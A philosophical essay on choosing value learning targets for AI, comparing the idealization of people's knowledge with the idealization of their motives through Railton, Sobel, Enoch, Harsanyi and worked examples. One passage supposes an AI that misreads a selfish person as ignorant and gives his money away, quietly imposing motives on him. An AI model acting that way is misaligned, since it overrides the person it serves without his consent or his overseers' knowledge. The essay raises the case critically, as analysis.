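# Idealizing Knowledge and Idealizing Motivation in Value Learning Targets

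## Two ways to improve on what people want

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system learns from people what it should pursue, so that programmers don't have to specify the goal in advance. Designers still have to choose the *value learning target*, which is what they want the system to learn. The target might be people's actual wishes, or the wishes people would have under better conditions. Designers who choose the second have to say which conditions count as better. These conditions could improve two different things about a person, what they know and what they care about. Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from moral philosophy, where people have argued for well over a century about whether a person's good is what that person wants, or what that person would want if certain things were different.

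Acting on people's actual wishes can harm them when those wishes rest on false beliefs. Suppose a thirsty person reaches for a glass of bleach, believing that it holds water. In one sense they want to drink what is in the glass, but passing it to them would not help. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes the alternatives using terms from political theory, in which a delegate does what the voters ask and a trustee does what serves them. A delegate would pass the bleach to the person reaching for it. In AI, a delegate imitates people's past choices, while a trustee maximizes a learned estimate of their true welfare.

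What people want can be flawed for reasons other than ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want after changes such as learning more or thinking longer (their *extrapolated volition*), wherever those wishes agree. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the reason for extrapolating is that people as they are may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. Ignorance is a defect of knowledge, self-destructiveness looks more like a defect of motive, and bias could be either. *Position* (2026) describes the general move as a shift from revealed preference (what people's choices show they want) to an idealized target, and a proposal can make that shift while correcting only some of these defects.

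### What information can repair

The bleach case is easy because nothing is wrong with the person's *intrinsic desire*, which is a desire for something for its own sake and not as a means to something else. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Those actions therefore depend on the person's beliefs. The thirsty person wants relief from thirst and has a false belief about the glass, and together these produce a second desire, for that glass. Correcting the belief removes the second desire and leaves the first unchanged.

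Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, calls desires "motivated" when they depend on other desires through reasoning. For example, a person wants to spend the day at the beach and believes that the number 5 bus goes there, so they want to catch it. If they learn that the bus goes somewhere else, they should stop wanting to catch it but still want to go to the beach.

It is sometimes unclear whether information changes what a person wants or only shows them how to get it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but who would love the taste. One could insist that the person wanted tasty food all along and just didn't know that pineapple was a means to it, a reading that Sobel considers. But one could also say that the first bite creates a new liking.

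A *full-information theory* covers both readings. It is the view that what is good for a person is what the person would want if fully informed. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes the fully informed person as someone who understands her situation and the various ways her life might go, with her imagination as well as her intellect. Theories of this kind usually belong to *subjectivism about well-being*, the view that things are good for a person because the person has the right kind of desire for them. This is a stronger claim than that informed desires are a good guide to what is valuable on other grounds. Sobel argues that a subjectivist should prefer informed desires to actual ones because a desire based on a mistaken picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is.

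Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed ranking two options by the preferences of people fully acquainted with both. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and John Rawls among the later philosophers who developed or endorsed it. The debate continued in 2025, when Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* answered the main objections from economics and the philosophy of science, and Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* added a new one.

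### From wanting to advising

The simplest version of the theory, in which a person's good is whatever their fully informed self would want, fails in an ordinary case. Someone who wants to go to the cinema but does not know when the films start would do well to look up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and so has no wish to look them up. The theory therefore implies that looking them up is not part of the person's good.

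Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. It arises beyond the cinema example, with anything worth doing only because one is ignorant or fallible, such as asking for directions or getting a second opinion from a doctor. As Tubert explains, a person may have good reason to become better informed or more rational, but the ideal version of that person has no such reason because it is already both.

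Most people now start from the repair in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to end up in A's actual condition, rather than simply what A+ wants. In Railton's rough summary, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

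Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this by introspection, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, an informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find it to drink clear liquids. Taking both into account, he would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. An informed person who gives this kind of answer is an *ideal advisor*. This solves the problem in the cinema case, because an informed person who imagines not knowing the film times will want to look them up in that situation.

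The change from wanting to advising has a second benefit. Tubert discusses a case, which Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson, of a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that she wants to hit the winner in the face with her racquet. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from swinging, so telling her to do the same would be terrible advice. Her advisor, who knows about the anger, would treat this weakness as one of the facts of the situation and tell her to leave the court and calm down.

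However, Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that asking for advice brings in the advisor's attitude to the person receiving it. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We learn about John's goals from this wish, but not about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an informed self might want a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for its ignorant counterpart, and we would conclude only that it had a perverse wish to see the counterpart suffer. The model works if the advisor has good will, but Shemmer argues that we cannot simply add benevolence to the definition of well-being. Being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's well-being, so the definition would be circular.

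Good will is a motive, so a theory that seems to add only knowledge may also depend on a modest motive. Railton's wording makes this less of a problem because A+ has to imagine being in A's place. Ordinary concern for oneself might then supply the motive, though not in someone who has little such concern to begin with.

The ideal advisor is easy to confuse with the *ideal observer*, an imagined judge who is both fully informed and impartial. Philosophers use the observer to define what is morally right, and the advisor to define what is good for one person. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all, and is disinterested and dispassionate. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes, whether making the gift is good for the giver remains an open question. An ideal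 observer is impartial by definition, so it cannot favour the giver over the recipients, whereas an ideal advisor can be as selfish as the person advised.

### Changing what people care about

*Informational idealization* means imagining a person with more or perfect knowledge, including a vivid grasp of what each option would be like, without directly changing anything else. *Motivational idealization* means imagining a person with different or better intrinsic desires, for example with malice removed or concern for others added. Don Loeb, a critic of full-information theories, remarked that we can imagine ourselves with perfect knowledge and the same motives. If that is right, the two kinds of idealization are separate choices, and someone who accepts the first needs a further argument for the second.

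Informational idealization can lead to new desires, but only by giving a person new knowledge. Motivational idealization changes the person's desires directly. The distinction depends on what the theorist changes, not on the desires that result. If a shopper learns how a factory treats its workers and starts to care about them, the idealization is informational, because the theorist has supplied only facts. If the theorist makes the shopper more caring and then asks what the shopper wants, the idealization is motivational, even if the shopper ends up buying the same shirt.

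A theorist who idealizes only a person's knowledge must accept whatever desires remain once that person knows the facts. Railton accepts that, depending on a person's makeup, their good might include things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call a cruel end morally bad than deny that it could be part of anyone's good. That seems honest as an account of one person's good, but it is less comfortable as a specification for a machine that will act on the result.

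Motivational idealization comes in two forms, which differ in who sets the standard. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not. Removing the desire changes Harriet in a way she already favours, so it is *self-endorsed motivational idealization*. If a colleague has the same desire but enjoys it, removing it means applying someone else's standard. This is *imposed motivational idealization*, which covers any change dictated by someone else's standard, even if the person also wants the change.

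More facts wouldn't solve Harriet's problem, so the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* lists two strategies for limiting which desires count. One counts the desires people would have if they were better informed. The other gives priority to higher-order desires, which are desires about what one desires. A person can know everything about a drug, crave it, and still wish to be free of the craving.

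### Cases on the border

Carlsmith lists eight cases in which we might be tempted to appeal to an idealized self, and thinks that only one is straightforwardly a mistake about means. In that case, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually a non-conscious robot built by aliens. Several of the other cases are hard to classify as idealizing either knowledge or motivation.

Vivid imagination is hard to classify as an improvement in knowledge or in motivation. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano with the money. If he vividly pictured what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. Sobel would let an accurate impression of what an option is like count as a fact, so on his view Denny was missing a fact. He also notes that David Lewis required the idealized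 person only to imagine with perfect accuracy, not to know every truth. But Denny already had the numbers right, and picturing the lives changes how strongly they move him, which sounds like a change of motive. The definition above treats vividness as informational, but it asks for a vivid grasp of *each* option, so Denny should also get an equally vivid picture of twenty years at the piano.

Consistency is harder, I think it is fair to say, than it looks.

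Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to trade holiday tickets round the circle. She may well not realize that she loses money this way, but learning it wouldn't settle which of the three preferences she should drop. The stakes are clearer with Giovanni, who holds three conflicting beliefs: one may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, one may buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief, which would let him carry on as before. If he gave up the second, he would have to become far more generous, and if he gave up the first, he could let the child drown. Giovanni gains knowledge when he notices the conflict, but choosing which belief he should give up looks a lot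 like choosing his motives.

Giving someone more self-control may also change their motives. Suppose a boulder has trapped Ernesto, and he will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really does not want to, though he would want himself to do it if he could reflect calmly. More willpower would not give him a new end, since he already wants to live, but it would change which desire he acts on. If the strength of a desire is part of what the desire is, that is a change of motive too. The advisor model avoids some of this problem because only the advisor needs to be calm and can treat Ernesto's panic as part of his circumstances, like the squash player's anger, but someone still has to decide that the calm judgment is the one that counts.

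### Ann, Ben and Cal

A small model shows how far apart the targets can be. Suppose a person can give up one unit of their own benefit, and that strangers then gain *b* units. Let *w* be the weight the person puts on strangers' benefit relative to their own, so that with *w* = 0.1 a gain to strangers counts for a tenth as much as the same gain to oneself. Giving costs 1 and is worth *w* × *b* by the person's own lights, so the person gives when

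*w* × *b* > 1.

Ann, Ben and Cal all believe that *b* is 2, but it is actually 20. Ann has *w* = 0.1. Ben has *w* = 0.01 and wishes it were 0.1. Cal also has *w* = 0.01 but is content with it. The table shows *w* × *b* for each person under four possible targets. The last three use the true value of *b*.

| Target | Ann | Ben | Cal | Who gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual wishes | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Nobody |
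| Informed wishes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Ann |
| Self-endorsed motives | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | Ann and Ben |
| Imposed motives (*w* = 0.1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | All three |

People who believe that *b* is 2 will give only if their *w* is above 0.5. Learning that *b* is actually 20 lowers that threshold to 0.05, which is enough for Ann to give but not Ben or Cal, who would give only if *b* exceeded 100. Better motives alone would not be enough either, since Ann already has the weight that Ben wishes he had and still gives nothing until she learns that *b* is 20.

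Ben and Cal make the same choice at every value of *b*. An AI that only watched what they gave could not tell them apart, and would need another way to find out what Ben wishes about himself.

The model simplifies by reducing a person's concern for everyone else to one number and by assuming that Ben would keep his wish after learning about *b*. The second assumption is not obvious, because a weight of 0.1 would never have led Ben to give anything at *b* = 2, but it leads him to give up a unit at *b* = 20.

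The biggest assumption is that information leaves *w* unchanged. Railton observes that people who become more alike in their beliefs tend to become more alike in their desires, and Denny's change of heart about the piano could be a case of *w* rising. If full information pushed Cal's weight above 0.05, Cal would give under the informed-wishes target without anyone having to impose anything. Full information could also push Ann's weight below 0.05, and then correcting what people know would leave all three giving nothing.

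## The case for correcting knowledge and leaving motives alone

Suppose Cal learns everything about what his money would do for strangers, pictures it vividly, and still prefers to keep it. A theorist who idealizes only knowledge would not correct him any further. On this view, Cal may be selfish, and we may think less of him for it, but he is no longer wrong about what he wants. The position appeals to people who think that a person's own desires settle what is good for that person, but who also see that people often want things they have pictured wrongly. Its defenders have to explain why they may correct Cal's beliefs about giving but not his motives.

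### Four ways to inform a person

Henry Sidgwick gave the position its best-known phrase in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He wrote that if we define "good" by desire at all, we should look at what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having the thing would be like. An emotional forecast requires more than a list of facts. A student might know a junior doctor's hours and salary and still have no idea how the fourth night shift in a row feels.

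Sidgwick also requires the person to suppose they could get the thing by voluntary action. Prudent people suppress desires for what they think is out of reach, such as perfect health or great wealth, but they don't judge those things any less good. Someone with an incurable illness therefore has to set aside a *true* belief before their desire for health counts at full strength. So even this early version does slightly more than add knowledge, though it leaves the person's character unchanged. Sidgwick notes that "desirable" here need not mean what people ought to desire.

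Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a process closer to a course of treatment, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Only desires that survive this count as rational. For example, a woman whose parents scolded her for playing might grow up unable to relax. Brandt would call her aversion to play irrational because it rests on overgeneralizing a link between play and punishment that held only in her childhood home. If she reminded herself of this often enough, the aversion might wear off.

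Brandt therefore allows motives, including intrinsic desires, to change, but only in response to facts. He called this process "value-free reflection", and nobody tells the woman what she should want while she goes through it.

Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* questions whether the test picks out the right desires. Almost any desire that people acquire through conditioning could conceivably fade under enough reminders, so the test might count almost all of them as irrational. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only so far as the reminders would *actually* diminish it. Piper replies that this draws no distinction, because "would" already refers to imagined cases. That reply seems too quick, since a psychologist could study whether a fear would fade under a given course of reminders, much as an engineer can ask whether a bridge would hold a given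 load. But Brandt's answer does have the awkward result that one person could keep a desire that another with exactly the same knowledge would lose, simply because the first person's conditioning was more stubborn.

Railton gives A+ more knowledge and imagination than A, and directly changes nothing else about him. According to Zhuang, Railton wants natural facts, independent of anyone's opinions, to constitute what is good for a person. (Zhuang doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals, and focuses on things that are good for someone without reference to their other interests.) This aim helps explain why Railton does not also make A+ kinder than A. He would have to say why kindness counts as an improvement, and his answer would probably be a moral judgment rather than a fact about A.

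David Lewis asks for less information than Railton. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, mainly full imaginative acquaintance, which is Lewis's term for picturing the thing accurately. Lewis also tests a different attitude from Railton. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't does not value the drug. Lewis acknowledges a problem with leaving motives alone. If our dispositions settle what is valuable, different dispositions would seem to have made different things valuable. He denies that his theory quite implies this, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort".

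These tests can disagree about the woman who cannot relax. By Sidgwick's test, she might do better to stay at her desk, because a perfect forecast of a free afternoon would include the guilt she would feel throughout. Brandt would have her rehearse the facts until the guilt faded, if it did, and would count what she wanted afterwards. Her A+ would know that she would be miserable today and that the misery would probably pass with practice, and might want her to start with half an hour. Lewis would ask whether she would want to want a life with leisure in it once she had fully imagined it. Under all four tests, her own responses settle whether leisure is worth having.

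### Enoch's watch

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues against all such theories. Someone who tells the time by a watch can make it more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. This makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, even a stopped watch would be right, and nobody would have reason to charge it for the sake of accuracy.

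Applied to desires, the argument goes like this:

1. For a subjectivist, desires make things good and don't detect a value that was already there.
2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that it will then do better at detecting something independent of it.
3. If desires make things good, there is nothing independent for them to detect.
4. So subjectivists cannot use the natural reason to explain why informed desires should count for more than actual ones.

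Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They can easily explain why actual desires should count, but a theory built on actual desires gives badly wrong answers, such as that it would have been good for the thirsty person to get the bleach. A theory built on informed desires gives much better answers, but the obvious reason to prefer it is that informed people are better at spotting what is good for them, and subjectivists can't say that without giving up subjectivism.

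Enoch argues that a subjectivist can't justify idealizing desires just by saying that it gives better answers. Even if informed desires always gave the right answers, so would many other possible theories, including a mere list of everything that is good for each person. We need some further reason to accept the informed-desire theory. Sobel finds it odd to suspect full-information theorists of rigging their theory to reach conclusions they already believed. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make the theory a poor choice for that purpose.

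Lewis suggested a defence based on how people make decisions. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch replies that this habit is better explained by ordinary people's unreflective realism about value. They imagine things more fully because they believe this helps them detect value that is there anyway. Even if they are wrong, the habit shows only what they believe, not that informed desire is what makes something good.

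Enoch leaves subjectivists one defence. They can admit that the ordinary idea of value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps the parts worth keeping. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't work against such a *revisionary* theory. This narrows his conclusion considerably, since Sobel counts Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams among the people who offered their theories in that spirit. The concession matters even more for AI, because designers who choose a value learning target are deciding what a machine should aim at, not analysing what the word "good" means, and they can say openly that they are proposing something new.

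But a revisionary theorist still has to choose which improvements go into the replacement concept. One theorist might propose a concept of a person's good that uses better information, and another might add better motives. Both could claim to keep what was worth keeping in the original concept. So the defence that survives Enoch's objection does little to support correcting only knowledge.

### Sobel's ice cream

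Sobel offers a reason that does distinguish correcting knowledge from correcting motives. To test carefully which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are comparably hungry for each, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. These steps idealize the conditions, but nobody has to know in advance which flavour should win, and the test can be double-blind so that nobody can steer the result.

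On this view, Enoch is right that idealizing helps people discover a fact that already exists, but wrong about which fact it is. The tester helps the taster find out what each flavour is like to eat, which is an ordinary fact about experience, rather than which flavour the taster ought to like. Full-information theorists likewise give people a more accurate impression of what each job or marriage would be like, and then let them decide which they prefer.

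Accuracy matters because an ignorant desire is for an option as the person falsely imagines it. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. Sobel grants that she wants to marry him in the usual sense, but argues that her desire wouldn't survive an accurate view of the marriage. This is roughly what people mean when they later say they never *really* wanted something. If a theory makes a person's good depend on whether they want an option, it seems natural to check that they want the option as it actually is.

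Sobel also briefly considers a Humean argument that, because the role of reason is to find out what is true, desires formed with knowledge of all the facts are as rational as desires can be. He sets it aside because Lewis did not require all the facts and Williams required only the absence of false belief, which suggests that they cared about seeing the option properly rather than being as rational as possible.

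I think Sobel's reply succeeds against Enoch's claim that subjectivists have no reason to idealize. He uses the ice cream example only to show that someone can design such a procedure without rigging it, and he admits that subjectivism is much more contentious outside matters of taste. Even in this example, the tester has to make a small choice about the taster's state as well as about the information. Making the taster equally hungry for every flavour keeps the comparison fair, but the tester still has to decide how hungry. A person might prefer sorbet when full and toffee when starving, and both preferences could rest on an accurate impression, so accuracy doesn't settle which condition should count.

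Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealization can be in a subjectivist theory. He agrees that subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. Sobel himself raised a practical difficulty in 1994, which is that no one may be able to perfectly forecast every life they could lead.

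### Why this reason does not reach altruism

Imagine that the ice-cream tester notices that the taster dislikes pistachio and gives them a drug that makes them love it. The taster now picks pistachio, but the drug gave them no better idea of what pistachio is like, and nobody would report it as their favourite flavour. The tester might have had an excellent motive, such as having plenty of pistachio and not much of anything else. But that reason concerns other people's ice cream, so it has no place in a test of what this person likes.

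Cal's case is similar. Once he knows how much strangers would gain, giving still isn't worth it to him. It becomes worth it if someone raises the weight he puts on strangers to 0.1. But the strangers gain no more than before, and Cal already knew what they would gain. He doesn't understand the option any better, so Sobel's reason for improving Cal's information doesn't support changing the weight.

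It gives no argument against the change either. Someone who wants to make Cal more altruistic needs a different reason, and Enoch's watch example shows what kind of reason it is likely to be. If they say that altruistic people reach better conclusions about what to do, they are treating Cal's motives as an instrument that should detect something, and they need to explain what it detects. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's desires can answer that it detects those facts, but a subjectivist can't. So Enoch's challenge, which he aimed at informed desires, is a stronger objection to improved motives, at least when a subjectivist proposes the improvement.

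How much Sobel's reason supports depends on what counts as information about an option. A perfect forecast of giving might cover only what it would be like for Cal to have given. But the option also includes what happens to the strangers, so understanding it accurately might include knowing what their lives would be like with and without the money. Cal would need much more imagination to meet this second standard, but meeting it would still be an improvement in his knowledge, and a theorist could adopt it without correcting Cal's motives.

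Brandt's own work suggests how easily a theory can assume a motive without stating it. He wanted to move from informed desire to a moral theory by arguing that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that a person would make this choice mainly because she was already benevolent, rather than because of the therapy. If Piper is right, Brandt's informed but unkind person could complete the therapy and choose a society with a different moral code.

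### The demand that a good not be alien

Railton had a further reason for tying people's good to their own motives. He argued that something can be intrinsically valuable for a person only if they would find it compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. An account on which a person's good could have no appeal for them would be "intolerably alienating". People in this debate call this general idea *internalism* about a person's good, because it requires a link between what is good for someone and what can move them.

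Enoch thinks that this requirement favours people's uninformed desires. If a good has to suit me, it should suit me as I am, not a better-informed character who shares my history. Sobel disagrees. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has a real connection to it, even though they don't want any now. This is why parents tell children to try things, and why travellers ask locals about restaurants without fearing that the answer will give them alien desires.

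Someone could say of both butter pecan and altruism that "you would want this if things were different", but what has to change differs between the two. The person who tries butter pecan responds to it with the tastes they already had. Cal has already looked at giving as clearly as anyone could, and given his existing concerns, he still doesn't want it strongly enough. To change that, somebody would have to give him new concerns, and the same method could make him want anything. Presumably some change to Cal's brain would make him find collecting bottle tops deeply compelling, and we don't conclude that bottle tops are good for him.

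A theorist could solve this problem by claiming that a fully rational person would care about strangers. Railton's wording arguably allows this, since it asks what people would find attractive if they were *rational*. But the claim is a strong one about rationality, and a theorist who relies on it has gone well beyond telling Cal the facts.

A better objection to defending every motive on grounds of non-alienation is that people can be alienated from desires they really have, as Harriet is from her wish to see her co-worker suffer. Sobel makes a version of this point when he argues against Enoch that deferring to all of a person's actual desires, including those the person disowns, is a poor way to keep their good from being alien to them. Full information doesn't solve the problem, since a disowned desire like Harriet's can survive it. Connie Rosati responded by looking to the desires people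 would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Sobel resists this proposal, though he thinks it connects people to their good better than Enoch's does.

So if the aim is to find out what is good for Cal, who is content as he is, non-alienation is a good reason not to add altruism to his motives. It is a much weaker reason to preserve Harriet's sadism. In both cases it limits only claims about a person's own good, so someone can accept it and still think that Cal ought to give the money away.

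### The same idea as an AI target

An AI could apply the position fairly directly if it could model a person's beliefs separately from their intrinsic desires. Write *P*(*o* | *a*) for how likely the person thinks outcome *o* is if they take action *a*, and *U*(*o*) for how much they want that outcome for its own sake. Suppose that the person picks the action with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

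where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The AI replaces *P* with its own, more accurate probabilities, keeps *U* as it is, and works out which action now comes top.

In the bleach case, suppose the thirsty person values drinking water from the glass at 1, drinking bleach at −100, and drinking water from the tap at 0.8, because they would have to walk to the tap. They are 99.9% sure that the glass holds water, so drinking from it is worth 0.999 − 0.1 to them, or about 0.9, which is more than the tap. The AI is 99% sure that the glass holds bleach. With the AI's probabilities and the person's desires, drinking from the glass is worth about −99 and the tap is still worth 0.8. The AI therefore fetches water from the tap, without a programmer having told it that drinking bleach is bad for people. The same substitution gives the informed wishes of Ann, Ben and Cal, where *b* changes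 from 2 to 20 and *w* stays the same.

Correcting knowledge appeals to designers partly because they can check the knowledge they add. They can compare the AI's probabilities with what happens and see whether those probabilities are more accurate than the person's. No comparable experiment can show that the right value for Cal's *w* is 0.1.

The hard part is separating beliefs from desires. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach might think it is water, or might know it is bleach and want to die, and the reach alone doesn't show which. Likewise, Ann and Cal both keep their money while they believe that *b* is 2. Ann would start giving if she believed that *b* was above 10, and Cal only if he believed that it was above 100, so an AI could tell them apart by watching what they do when they believe that *b* is, for example, 50. If it never gets the chance, it might assume that Cal is like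 Ann and doesn't know how much good his money would do, and then give his money away in the name of correcting his information. An AI that always explained bad behaviour by ignorance would in effect be imposing better motives on people, and its designers might not notice.

Keeping *U* fixed is also stricter than what most of these philosophers intended. Sidgwick and Brandt both let a person's desires respond to a vivid encounter with the facts. Sobel gives the example of a person who has never tasted pineapple. If the AI has recorded an intrinsic desire for tasty food, it can work out that pineapple would satisfy that desire. But if it has recorded only a list of foods the person currently wants, pineapple isn't on the list, and no improvement in *P* will add it. To follow Sidgwick, the AI would have to predict how *U* would change once the person knew what pineapple was like. That prediction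 is harder because it depends on how this particular person would react, so the AI can't make it from its knowledge of the world alone.

Railton's version also requires the AI to keep the person's original beliefs. It should use its own beliefs to decide what would be good for Lonnie, but Lonnie's beliefs to predict what he will do and feel. Lonnie still craves milk and doesn't know that he is dehydrated. If the AI expected him to welcome a glass of water as Lonnie-Plus would, it would misjudge how unpleasant he would find the water, and perhaps whether he would drink it.

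Designers would also have to decide whether the AI should serve everything a person would want if informed, or only the part that concerns the person's own good. Philosophers who use informed desire to define well-being usually exclude some desires, because otherwise they can't explain how someone could knowingly sacrifice their own good for another person's. Sobel notes that it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires to exclude. Philosophers who use informed desire to define reasons for action have typically included all of them. The choice makes little difference for Cal, who keeps his money either way. But Ann, once informed, wants to give hers to strangers. An AI that served all her informed wishes would help her do it, while an AI that served only her own good might have to ignore her concern for the strangers and advise her to keep the money, acting more selfishly on her behalf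 than she would herself.

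## The case for making the ideal judge impartial or altruistic

Learning the facts makes Ann generous, but it might only make a cruel person better at cruelty. Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, imagines a man who tortures a baby for fun. The man knows exactly what he is doing, and fun is the only thing he wants for its own sake. David Hume held that such desires are neither true nor false, so on his view no fact could show the man's desire to be mistaken. Smith adds that a follower of Hume might even have to criticize the man for *not* torturing the baby, since holding back would suggest he had misjudged how to get what he wanted.

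Vivid imagination may not help either. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century utilitarian, wanted people to judge an action by imagining what it would be like to be each person it affects. He thought this would lead them to want whatever best satisfied everyone's preferences. But as Smith (2025) recounts in *The Ethics of Agency*, Hare at first allowed for two kinds of exception. Fanatics would complete the exercise and still want something else done in every such case, and amoralists would complete it without forming any general desire about such cases.

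Hare later argued that fanatics must either have failed to imagine the victim's position properly or be inconsistent. He claimed that if I really know how much I would want the pain to stop in the victim's place, I must now want it to stop in that situation just as much. According to Smith, few people accepted this. The torturer looks like a counterexample, because he may know exactly how much the baby wants the pain to stop and enjoy inflicting it for that reason.

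Some philosophers have therefore changed the ideal judge's motives as well as the judge's knowledge. The mildest change removes favouritism, a stronger one excludes hostile desires, and the strongest adds concern for other people.

### Removing favouritism

A judge whose brother is on trial should step aside, even if she knows the case better than anyone else. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) applies the same idea to morality as a whole. Its ideal observer is informed, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Because Firth defines what is right by the observer's reactions, he leaves moral facts out of the observer's knowledge to keep the definition from being circular.

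Firth does not list benevolence among the ideal observer's traits. Being disinterested doesn't guarantee it, because someone can be impartially indifferent to everyone, or impartially cruel. A torturer who would enjoy any baby's pain equally is impartial in this sense. The requirement that the observer be dispassionate might rule him out, but the requirement that the observer be otherwise normal seems to do so most clearly, since normal people don't enjoy torturing babies. If Firth's observer is kind, the kindness probably comes from an assumption about what people are normally like. Anyone who thinks normal people care too little about strangers will want to add a further requirement.

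Impartiality makes a large difference if the observer also wants people to be better off. Such an observer counts a stranger's gain as much as Cal's own, so *w* is 1, and the observer approves of giving whenever *b* is above 1. Ben, by contrast, wishes his *w* were only 0.1. Even if *b* is mistakenly taken to be 2, this observer would want all three to give.

Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe argues that this takes the idealization too far, because ordinary people can't easily find out how such a being would react, and it is unclear why its reactions should bind or motivate them.

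Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator because people can construct it from their own experience. We grow up judging others and noticing that they judge us, and we come to want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Then we discover that the people judging us are often misinformed or have something to gain, so we instead imagine how a fair and well-informed bystander would see our conduct.

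This bystander could still share the prejudices of a whole society. A slaveholder might try hard to be fair to everyone concerned but count only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which "everyone concerned" means everyone the action affects, including the slaves. Ben-Moshe argues that the impartial spectator is supposed to be *any* other person, rather than a representative of one society, so there is no good reason to count only slaveholders.

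### Excluding malice

The economist and utilitarian John Harsanyi wanted to add up what everyone wants. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Even after this correction, he excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

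A simple case shows why he needed this second step. Suppose that 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit from watching a man suffer, and that the man would lose 100. None of the spectators has false beliefs or would lose interest after learning more. Adding up everyone's informed preferences gives a total of +900, which favours the show. If we exclude the spectators' desire to see him suffer, the total is −100.

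Harsanyi gave a principled argument for excluding malicious preferences. He held that our moral obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. If I help you get what you want out of goodwill, that goodwill can't oblige me to help you hurt somebody else out of spite. So the reason for counting people's preferences is also a reason to leave out the malicious ones. The spectators still count as members of the moral community, and their desires for food, sleep and company get full weight.

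This change doesn't affect Cal. He is selfish, but he doesn't want strangers to suffer, so he has no malice to exclude. The change does affect Harriet's colleague, who wants a co-worker to fail and enjoys wanting it.

The boundary of malice is often unclear. A chess player wants her opponent to lose, but she would probably be just as happy to beat a computer, which suggests she doesn't want anyone to suffer for its own sake. A nurse who wants a colleague's undeserved bonus cancelled might be envious, or might care about fairness. A victim of an assault might want the attacker to suffer, even if the suffering would deter nobody. Whether this is malice or justice is a moral question that someone has to answer before adding up people's preferences.

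### Deriving altruism from agency

Michael Smith tries to derive the added motives from what it is to be an agent, rather than choose them himself. Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism*. Earlier, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people with all the relevant information and perfectly coherent desires would end up wanting the same things for their own sake.

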